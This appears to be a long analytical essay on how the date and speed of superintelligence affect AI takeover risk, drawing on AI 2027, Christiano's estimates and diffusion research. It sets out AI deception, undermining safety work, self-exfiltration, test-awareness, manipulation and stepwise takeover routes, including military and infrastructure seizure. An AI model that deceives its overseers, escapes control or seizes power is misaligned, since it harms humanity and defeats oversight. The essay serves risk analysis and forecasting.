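| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Within months, several AIs divide up industry and become too well defended to stop |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | AIs chase measurable targets, and people lose influence without any moment of takeover |
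| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | People patch each failure until the AIs control what their overseers can see |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Automated companies maximise output and use up resources that people need |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | AIs that seek influence behave well until a war or disaster leaves people too weak to regain control |
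| Soft takeoff, then decisive advantage | Gradual | One | One AI improves itself faster than its rivals, then defeats them all |

Sudden takeover scenarios require an extremely capable AI but little human error, because nobody has time to respond once the AI exists. Gradual scenarios can involve weaker AI, but they need a reason why so many people keep deploying it for years despite the warning signs. A writer who stretches takeoff from six months to six years therefore has to add such a reason. The usual one is competition between companies or countries.

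Moving the date is different from slowing takeoff. In the brain-in-a-box story, the jump happens in a world much like today's. If it happened in 2045 instead, other AIs might already largely run the world. None of the seven stories combines a sudden jump with a heavily automated world, although a scenario with a late date and a fast takeoff would need to.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and has a SAR, Agent-4, by September. About 300,000 copies run at roughly 50 times human thinking speed. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest, and it ends up with the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence. Staff find signs that it is undermining safety work, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A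 committee of executives and officials then votes on whether to keep using it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Its advice is excellent, and officials come to depend on it. Each government fears the other's weapons, so both put AI in charge of military production, and by the end of 2028 the new factories make a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that puts a joint successor in charge. This successor is loyal to neither country, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone.

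In the scenario, people have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, two and a half years before the visible takeover. In between, diseases and poverty disappear, and people joke about those who had predicted disaster.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, establishes that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down. It then builds a weaker system that reasons in readable English, so people can see when it is plotting. The company loses its lead as a result, and the President compensates by merging the five next-largest American projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 the researchers have a training method that instils the right aims, and superintelligence arrives in April.

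Superintelligence therefore arrives only four months later in the ending where people survive. By then the AI could prevail over people, it has half the world's AI chips, and robot factories are on the way, so only one of the five conditions, conflicting aims, is missing. Kokotajlo and colleagues present this as an uncomfortable escape. The AIs have written most of the evidence for their own safety, and some staff beg for more time. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials ends up in charge of the superintelligence.

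### Christiano's scenario

In November 2026 Paul Christiano described a faster route to takeover. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He is known for gradual scenarios because he wrote *What failure looks like* and the story about patching each failure. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and that he had changed his mind partly because AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

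*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines the steps of an AI takeover. AI begins to improve itself rapidly inside a leading company. A group of the company's own AI agents gains effective control of the company and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally they overthrow the American government. All of this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months. The AI takes power without waiting to be trusted, whereas in *AI 2027* governments hand over power because the AI seems to deserve it.

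Christiano gave several probabilities, and each has its own condition.

| Event | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | Developers do not slow down |
| Takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None; this is his overall estimate |
| Takeover within a year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
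| Takeover within three years | About 50% | Development continues as fast as possible |

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises the first row as a one in three chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government". The distinction matters little to Christiano, who thinks people would have very little chance of controlling such AI. He defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the decisions on Earth, as people do now, and someone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes that definition from the first of his lectures in Toronto. The definition doesn't require anyone to die, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would.

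The 10% combines the chance that superintelligence arrives within the year with the chance that a takeover follows. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that developers slow down enough to remove the risk for that year. The risk if they don't slow down must then be 20%. Dividing that by one third gives a 60% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. If the chance of a slowdown is only 20%, the same steps give 12.5% and then 38%. (This assumes that only a superintelligence could take over, and that it would do so before the year was out.)

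Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence until 2035 can discard Christiano's one in three and his 10%, but still needs a view on the 38–60%. His scenario could still hold with the later date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

### The conditions in 2027, 2035 and 2045

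Suppose that superintelligence arrives in one of these three years, each time after a takeoff of less than a year.

The AI's ability to prevail depends least on the date, because it nearly follows from the definition of superintelligence. Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it. The date does affect how much ability a takeover requires, because an AI that already runs factories, logistics and weapons needs less skill to take control than one that starts with nothing. By 2045 an AI well short of superintelligence might manage it, and the point of no return could come years before the scenario's date for superintelligence.

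Extra years could do most to prevent conflicting aims. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. By that argument, a superintelligence built in 2045 with 2025 methods would be just as dangerous. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, but several together might do better. If three approaches each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66% if their chances are independent, but still 30% if they would all fail for the same reason. More years would help most if researchers spent them finding approaches that fail for different reasons.

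Some of this work can't be done until the dangerous system exists. In the slowdown ending, the researchers succeed within a few months of catching Agent-4 lying, which would make those months more useful than several earlier years. Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wants to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would lengthen takeoff and also move the date.

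A misaligned AI inside a leading company already has the company's computing power, and in *AI 2027* it never needs to escape. By the estimate in the discussion of takeoff, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, so the two billion copies in Christiano's story would need software a hundred times as efficient, or a great many other people's chips. If the supply of chips doubles every two years after 2027, the same share of it would run 320 million copies by 2035 and 10 billion by 2045. The chips would probably also be in more places and harder to switch off together, though governments might know where they were. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States requires every chip to carry location tracking.

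The main obstacle to an AI takeover in 2027 is the AI's lack of physical means. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) lists three ways an AI could get military power: seizing existing weapons, building its own, or persuading armed forces not to fight. As a company commander in the US Army, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He thinks AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid, because people operate the equipment and most of it isn't connected to the internet. Armies also replace equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

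*AI 2027* gets around this by having people build the AI's robots for it. American factories make about a million cars a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Rodriguez describes a version from Kokotajlo in which superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. Production in *AI 2027* later reaches a million robots a month, and a year's output at that rate would be six times the number of American troops. Most of those robots would be factory machines, but they could build other robots. If superintelligence arrived in 2045, such factories might already be running. Patel reports that even Erdil, who expects full automation only around 2040, thinks AI will be able to make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

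The date affects resistance in both directions. Later dates give governments time to pass laws, rehearse emergencies and secure their networks, and give defenders better AI of their own. *AI 2027* largely leaves out that last possibility, according to *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which asks what would happen if both sides had AI superpowers instead of one. It considers the deadly biological attack in particular to be far from certain to succeed. (How capable the defenders' AI is depends on the lead between rivals.)

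But society's dependence on AI grows too. A government that shut down AI in 2027 would disrupt offices and software companies, whereas in 2045 it might also shut down hospitals, farms and the electricity grid. At any date, the public might also disagree about whom to resist. Christiano expects a misaligned AI to recruit human allies and turn groups against each other. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that a person on the street might not be able to tell whether AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

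The next table puts invented probabilities on the conditions. Each one assumes that superintelligence has arrived and that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could prevail | 90% | 90% | 90% | Little change, since it nearly follows from the definition |
| Aims conflict and go uncorrected | 50% | 35% | 25% | More safety research and law |
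| Enough computing power | 80% | 90% | 90% | More chips in more places, partly offset by better tracking |
| Means to act physically | 50% | 80% | 95% | More robots and automated weapons |
| No effective resistance | 70% | 60% | 60% | More warning and better defences at first, then more dependence on AI |
| All five | 13% | 14% | 12% | The changes nearly cancel out |

The near tie is an accident of the numbers, and changing either of two assumptions breaks it.

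| Assumptions | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13% | 14% | 12% |
| Safety research and law achieve nothing (conflicting aims stay at 50%) | 13% | 19% | 23% |
| The AI can wait for robots (physical means are 95% at every date) | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Both changes | 24% | 23% | 23% |

A later date makes takeover more likely if the extra years don't improve the AI's aims, because the AI arrives in a world with more machines to control. If a shortage of robots only delays a takeover rather than preventing it, an early date is much more dangerous than it first looked. The second assumption seems reasonable, because in *AI 2027* the AI waits two and a half years while people build what it needs. Waiting carries little risk for the AI, since by then nobody is trying to stop it.

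 The wait costs it little, since by then nobody is trying to stop it.

To reach the 60% in the earlier calculation from Christiano's figures, each of the five conditions would need to be about 90% likely. A writer who moves superintelligence to 2045 and wants a safer world has to explain who used the extra years to correct the AI's aims, and how. If superintelligence stays in 2027, the writer has to explain how the AI gets hold of factories or weapons, or why it can safely wait.

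### Short timelines with a slow takeoff

Some people argue that short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination. If the SAR arrives early, they say, it will have fewer chips and robots to use, so progress afterwards will be slower and people will have longer to study a real system before superintelligence arrives.

We can test this with the earlier example, which has two years of general safety work starting in January 2027 and two more years of work that can't be done without a SAR to study.

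| SAR arrives | Length of takeoff | Superintelligence arrives | Safety work ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mid-2028 | 6 months | January 2029 | January 2031 | 2 years late |
| mid-2028 | 6 years | mid-2034 | January 2031 | 3.5 years early |
| mid-2040 | 6 months | January 2041 | mid-2042 | 1.5 years late |
| mid-2040 | 6 years | mid-2046 | mid-2042 | 4 years early |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the slow takeoff. With a slow takeoff, the early SAR is slightly worse than the late one, so short timelines help only if they make a slow takeoff more likely. Suppose that with an early SAR, the risk of takeover is 40% after a fast takeoff and 15% after a slow one, and that a later date lowers both risks by 5 percentage points. The early SAR is safer only if it raises the chance of a slow takeoff by more than 20 percentage points. Nobody has shown an effect that large, and within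 the next few years an early SAR probably makes a fast takeoff more likely.

Companies could also hurry to build the SAR and then slow down on purpose. Christiano doubts that they could do this safely now, because someone could steal the system, or the methods for building it, and carry on. According to Constantin, he estimates that fixing the companies' security would take at least some months, and possibly six to twelve. If that work starts only when the SAR arrives, a six-month takeoff could be over before the work is finished. So although the claim is right that a slow takeoff after an early SAR would be fairly safe, it gives little reason to hurry.

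### Learning from precursors

The case for slow takeoff also assumes that weaker systems will misbehave in ways that people can study and correct before stronger ones arrive. The summer of 2026 partly tested this assumption. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. OpenAI gave a partial public account at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that the events had been much worse than the company had implied.

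Outsiders had to wait two to three months for even a partial account. In *AI 2027*, where about four months separate the SAR from superintelligence, that delay would take up more than half of takeoff. In a six-year takeoff, it would take up less than 5%, leaving years to investigate and try remedies. This is good evidence that slow takeoff gives people more chances to learn.

They might not act on what they learned, because gradual danger may never give them a clear moment to stop. Suppose a company would cancel any release with at least a 5% risk of losing control, but each release carries a 2% risk. It never cancels one, and after ten releases the total risk is 18%. It would have cancelled a single release with an 18% risk. Each small step also brings benefits, and once people depend on them, going back gets harder. In gradual disempowerment, a long series of useful steps may lead to a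 loss of control without any single step being dangerous.

Quick fixes that remove visible failures but leave the AI's aims unchanged may also make the next, more powerful system look safer than it is. Christiano points out that AI systems can already tell when people are testing them, and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants, as Gibbs reports. An AI that planned far enough ahead would avoid small misdeeds altogether, leaving researchers with no precursors to study.

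Some abilities may also pass through the informative stage quickly, even if AI as a whole improves slowly. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never having beaten a human professional to never losing to the best.

On balance, slow takeoff still seems safer, because a fast one has most of the same problems and leaves less time to deal with them. In the race ending, the committee also has no clear moment to stop, because its evidence is worrying but ambiguous and a rival is two months behind. But slow takeoff's advantage could be small if nobody decides beforehand what evidence would make them stop. A company that capped total risk across releases at 5% would stop at the third release in the example above.

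### Doubts that superintelligence leads to takeover

Steckler's main argument is that the worst scenarios are improbable because they require many unlikely things to all happen, even though no single obstacle is insurmountable. The argument works well against one detailed scenario but less well against takeover in general, because an AI might have several routes. As an invented example, suppose each of his three routes to military power has three steps, and each step is 60% likely. Any one route then has a 22% chance of succeeding, but if the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 52%. The true figure in this example would be lower, because an alert government would guard against all three routes, so they aren't fully independent.

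His evidence about slow military change is harder to answer, but it gets weaker the later the date. It concerns armed forces that people still operate, and by 2045 those forces would have had almost twenty years to automate. He expects the world to become more alert to AI's dangers during such a long transition, but that alertness would have to outweigh the growing number of weapons that an AI could control.

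Other doubts concern what the AI would want. According to Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs were far more numerous and capable, and about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem fairly nice. If good behaviour carries over to superintelligence, the second condition fails and the other four hardly matter. An early date might then help, because the first superintelligence would resemble the AIs people already know. If AIs behave well only because training rewards it while people are in charge, their behaviour is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would act once it no longer needed human approval.

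People in general can also lose control to a small group that commands a superintelligent AI. In the slowdown ending, the AI obeys a committee, which ends up in control. An author who removes the AI's conflicting aims from a scenario still has to decide whose orders it follows, whenever superintelligence arrives.

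## Moving the date in a diffusion scenario

How easily an AI could take over depends partly on how many offices, factories and weapons already run on AI. Diffusion scenarios describe how AI spreads into them, which takes decades in most scenarios. The later superintelligence arrives, the more of this spread will already have happened, though superintelligence might also speed up the rest.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

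Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages in AI's spread through the economy. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. The table is based on Narayanan's slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
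| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | Capable models aren't yet reliable products |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay examining Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, quotes their example of a tool for detecting sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

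Early stages also have to wait for lessons from later ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. But self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because developers had to show that each version worked on real roads before they could safely try it in more places.

On this view, most of the time between an invention and its effects passes in the last two stages, where better methods help little. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main effects come 10 to 30 years after a capability first exists. Moving the capability's arrival from 2027 to 2029 would then move its main effects from 2037–2057 to 2039–2059, and those periods overlap for 18 of their 20 years. A two-year error in the capability's date would barely matter here, though it could make a scenario with a six-month takeoff wrong.

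In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices could lead to very different futures. Their account is therefore hard to test by moving a date, since it contains hardly any.

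By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had shifted their emphasis. They still saw people and institutions as the main limit, but they announced a new research organisation, STABL, which lists measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on its agenda. The 2025 guide had called AI researchers "nowhere close" to it. In the group's first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents wrote.

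They also treat slow institutions as something to fix, and criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking whether reforms could remove it. If reforms could, governments and companies could shorten the diffusion lag with or without superintelligence, so a scenario writer can't just copy the lag from the history of electricity.

### How far AI has spread

Published adoption rates for 2025 and 2026 range from about an eighth to nearly nine tenths, mostly because they count different things. Access is the easiest form of adoption to achieve. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 78% of American workers were at firms that had adopted AI by November 2025, though many of them may never have used it.

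Fewer people use AI themselves, and far fewer use it every day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI at work or at home in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users said they used it every week, but only a quarter, or about 16% of Americans, said they used it every day. At work, Allen reports that 41% of the workforce used it in November 2025, and 12% used it daily. Two of three surveys have since shown work use rising towards 50%, while the third shows a fall.

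Firms are further behind. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts US Census Bureau surveys in which the share of businesses using AI in any business function rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged recent surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) get 18% when they count firms equally but 32% when they weight them by employment, because large firms employ most people.

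Two changes to the Census survey could easily mislead a scenario writer. The Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, but in November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the new wording raised measured adoption from about 10% to about 18%, so a chart that joined the two series would show a jump caused by the wording. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has also used the term "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI. Future American statistics on business use of superintelligence may therefore include tools such as chatbots.

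None of these figures measures whether organisations have changed how they work. The closest evidence is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. It seems unlikely that many firms had reorganised, though some could have done so without seeing any gain yet.

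### Comparison with earlier technologies

Measured by the share of people who have used it, generative AI has spread faster than computers or the internet. Nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer after three. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming found that people also took up generative AI at work faster than they had the personal computer.

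Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a free chatbot is much easier than buying a computer. The August 2024 figure corresponded to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, and they think AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer when measured by hours of use. In the guide, they also object to treating ChatGPT's first two months as evidence of fast diffusion, since it apparently took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

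*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes the choice of comparison, arguing that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years instead of decades. The AI Futures Project adds that hours of use are a poor guide to importance, since an official could get the formula for a country's tariffs from a chatbot in one session.

The critics are clearly right that access to AI has spread fast, but it is too early to tell whether work will be reorganised around it as quickly. The gains from electricity took two to four decades, largely because owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors instead of just replacing the steam engine. ChatGPT is four years old. If companies reorganised around AI twice as fast as they did around electricity, the gains would still take 10 to 20 years, and surveys in 2026 would look much as they do.

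### Superintelligence in year 2, year 5 or year 10

Suppose that the share of organisations using AI follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, from 10% to 90% in ten years. The standard curve, called a logistic, gives the share in year *t* as

share = 1 / (1 + 9^(1 − *t*/5))

The last column of the table gives the chance that a firm with five essential suppliers has at least one that uses AI, assuming the suppliers adopt it independently.

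| Superintelligence arrives | Organisations using AI | Current growth per year | At least one of five suppliers uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 21% | 7 points | 69% |
| Year 5 | 50% | 11 points | 97% |
| Year 10 | 90% | 4 points | Almost 100% |

In year 2, a government could shut down AI without stopping most organisations, and even those using AI would mostly still have staff who remembered how to work without it. Society would be protected mainly by its low dependence on AI. Few courts, insurers or regulators would have dealt with a serious AI failure, and the organisations with the most experience would be enthusiasts, whose lessons might not suit a cautious hospital.

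By year 5, dependence would be much greater than the 50% suggests, because almost every firm would have a supplier that used AI. Adoption would also be growing at its fastest. Many organisations would be halfway through the change, having dropped their old procedures before properly testing the new ones. But they would have several years of accidents and lawsuits to learn from. Whether year 5 is safer than year 2 would depend on how quickly they learned and whether anyone kept the old procedures as a backup.

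In year 10, switching AI off could stop hospitals and food deliveries, and many of the people who once did the work by hand would have retired or lost practice. But institutions would also have had a decade to write rules, train inspectors and build defences. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, so we can't assume it will develop with time. If nobody builds it, society will depend on AI more in year 10 than in year 2 and be no better prepared for superintelligence. A decade of experience with weaker AI could also make people too trusting of a system that behaves differently.

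To use the curve, a writer must decide which year on it corresponds to the present, and that depends almost entirely on what the writer counts.

| Measure | Share | Year on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| American workers who use generative AI daily (November 2025) | 12% | 0.5 |
| American firms that use AI in any function (autumn 2026) | 24.6% | 2.5 |
| Customers of the payments company Ramp that paid for AI (September 2026) | 55.9% | 5.5 |
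| Survey respondents whose organisations regularly use AI (mid-2026) | Nearly 90% | Nearly 10 |

The last two figures come from Benaich (2026), *AI adoption in 2026*, who warns against treating them as estimates of the same thing. Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses, and a firm can pay for a tool that its staff don't use. The final row is from a McKinsey survey in which more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. For a scenario about dependence, daily use is a better guide than either figure.

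The Census figures also give a rough idea of the speed of adoption. The ratio of users to non-users rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in about ten and a half months. On a logistic curve, this ratio grows by a constant factor each year, here about 1.65. Going from 10% to 90% adoption requires the ratio to grow 81-fold, which would take nearly nine years, so the ten-year example is close to the present pace. At this pace, half of American firms would be using AI around the end of 2028, and 90% in spring 2033.

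On this curve, half of firms would be using some kind of AI when Ana's superintelligence arrived in January 2029, and about 94% would be when Ben's arrived in mid-2034. Most of that AI would be weaker than a SAR, and much of the use would be light.

The estimate assumes that nearly every firm eventually adopts AI, which may be wrong. AI use is lower in industries that involve physical work, such as farming, transport and construction, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. In the executive surveys tracked by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, only a net 4% of firms expect to start using AI in the next three years. But those surveys report much higher current adoption than the Census Bureau's, so fewer firms are left to start.

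### Whether superintelligence would do the adopting itself

The examples so far have assumed that superintelligence arrives partway along a curve without changing it. The AI Futures Project doubts that the curve would stay the same. People had to learn to use computers and redesign factories for electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could do the learning and redesigning itself. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that AI already fits into existing work almost as a junior colleague would, the way a lawyer consults a paralegal. *Lab vs. Life* likewise suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies required the job to change.

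If they are right, the history of electricity is the wrong guide to how long companies would take to adopt TED-AI. It might take them about as long as hiring a contractor, which is usually weeks. A contractor reads the manuals, learns the software and asks colleagues about the rest. Evidence from present AI counts slightly against this argument, because chatbots are very easy to start using and yet nine in ten executives report no effect. But chatbots can't do a whole job, so this is weak evidence about how quickly companies would adopt an AI that could.

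The Project also thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption. In one survey it cites, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. If a startup run by AI can undercut its competitors, they have to copy it or close, and either way AI does more of the work. Countries with strict rules could face the same pressure from countries with loose ones.

A third argument is that adoption by most of the economy may not matter. In *AI 2027*, the important adopters are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies use their own models immediately and face different bottlenecks from other firms. In a 2025 survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. That year, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, over a year before it does so in the scenario. Even if the average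 firm took decades to reorganise, an AI that advised ministers and generals could have a great deal of influence by then.

An AI could also act without anybody adopting it. In Christiano's scenario, nobody has to buy a licence or approve a budget before the AI agents take over. Diffusion lags can't be used to estimate how long an AI would take to seize a system that people hadn't given it access to.

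The argument about capable AI handling its own adoption matters mainly for fast takeoffs. The next table applies it to Ana and Ben's dates for wide use of SAR-level AI, under two assumptions. In the first, superintelligence makes all the remaining work ten times as fast. In the second, it speeds up everything except two years of approvals and physical work.

| Effect of superintelligence on the remaining lag | Ana: wide use | Ben: wide use |
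|---|---|---|
| None | mid-2033 | mid-2031 |
| Everything goes ten times as fast | June 2029 | mid-2031 |
| Everything except two years of fixed delays goes ten times as fast | spring 2031 | mid-2031 |

Ben's dates don't change, because SAR-level AI is already in wide use three years before superintelligence arrives on his timeline. Ana's dates move by two to four years. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the fixed delays. If superintelligence made the rest of the process a hundred times as fast instead of ten times, the date in the bottom row would move by less than three months.

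### Regulation, safety and clinical trials

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these fixed delays are long where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because simple models are easier to check. A more capable AI doesn't automatically remove this delay, because a hospital or court still needs evidence that it works there.

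The AI Futures Project considers those examples outdated because they date from the 2010s, when such predictions were among the few things AI seemed useful for. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two questions were presumably quite different, since "clinical decisions" can cover checking a dose as well as choosing a treatment. Doctors still made the decisions in both cases, so neither figure is evidence that hospitals would let AI treat patients alone.

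Regulation hasn't kept AI out of health care as a whole. In the latest Census figures charted by Kent Applied, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses use AI, slightly above the average. Much of that could be dictation and paperwork. A scenario should therefore give separate lags for different tasks within a hospital, since AI might write nearly all of the notes years before it could prescribe without a doctor.

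Clinical trials are the clearest case of a delay that better reasoning alone can't remove. To find out whether a drug helps patients live longer, someone has to give it to patients and wait. Kapoor and colleagues describe a debate in which enthusiasts say superintelligence will quickly cure nearly every disease, and sceptics answer that trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics that trials are the bottleneck, but ask whether simulated testing or different regulation could shorten them.

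An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new drug takes nine years: two to discover it, two to plan the trials and recruit patients, four to observe them, and one for the regulator's review. Superintelligence arrives in January 2029, and work on the drug starts at once.

| What changes | Total time | Drug available |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 years | January 2038 |
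| Everything except observation goes ten times as fast | 4.5 years | mid-2033 |
| Everything except observation goes a hundred times as fast | about 4 years | early 2033 |
| Ten times as fast, and the regulator accepts results after one year of observation | 1.5 years | mid-2030 |

Once AI has made the office work ten times as fast, one decision by a regulator saves three years, while speeding up that work another tenfold saves about five months. The regulator might make that decision if an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, reliably predicted survival, and a superintelligence could help find such signs. Showing that they were reliable would require patient data, some of which already exists from old trials. AI could also run many more trials at once and, since most drugs that enter trials fail, choose better drugs to test. The first cure might still take years, but dozens could then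 follow within months of each other.

The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both could be right, because approving a good drug sooner isn't against anyone's interests. Governments can also hurry without superhuman advice. In 2020, regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines less than a year after trials began. But that was an emergency, and the disease was spreading so fast that the benefits showed up within months. A drug meant to prevent dementia over twenty years would be much harder to rush.

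Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more doubtful that intelligence can replace institutions at all. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence wouldn't make a truly post-human bureaucracy possible. They expect AI's effects to come from a complex, imperfect technology colliding with societies that are also complex and imperfect. Their argument seems right for decisions that are slow because people want different things, such as where to build a power station. It is less convincing for delays caused by backlogs, missing data or a shortage of skilled staff, which capable AI could plausibly clear.

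Safety rules slow down the people who obey them. A company that wants to sell a cure has to run a trial, but someone who wants to release a pathogen doesn't. Long diffusion lags are therefore much better evidence that benefits will arrive slowly than that harm will. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most limits on an AI's power, such as monitoring and failsafes, should lie outside the AI, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. Those limits work only if people have built them by the time they are needed, which depends partly on when superintelligence arrives.

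In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They add that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong. So halving every lag to allow for their critics is risky. A writer would do better to prepare two versions, one in which the lags hold and one in which AI companies, governments and armies act on a superintelligence's advice within weeks while drug trials and power stations still take years.

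## Estimating how many actors will hold advanced AI

How well people could resist a takeover depends partly on whether another actor has AI nearly as good as the leader's. A scenario therefore needs estimates of how many actors hold advanced AI and of the lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next.

Advanced AI is fragmented when several companies and countries hold it under different rules. The largest group of holders could be people who use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. A company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a model if it keeps the model on its own computers, but not once people have downloaded the files.

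### The gaps in late 2026

The best American companies are very close in AI capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind.

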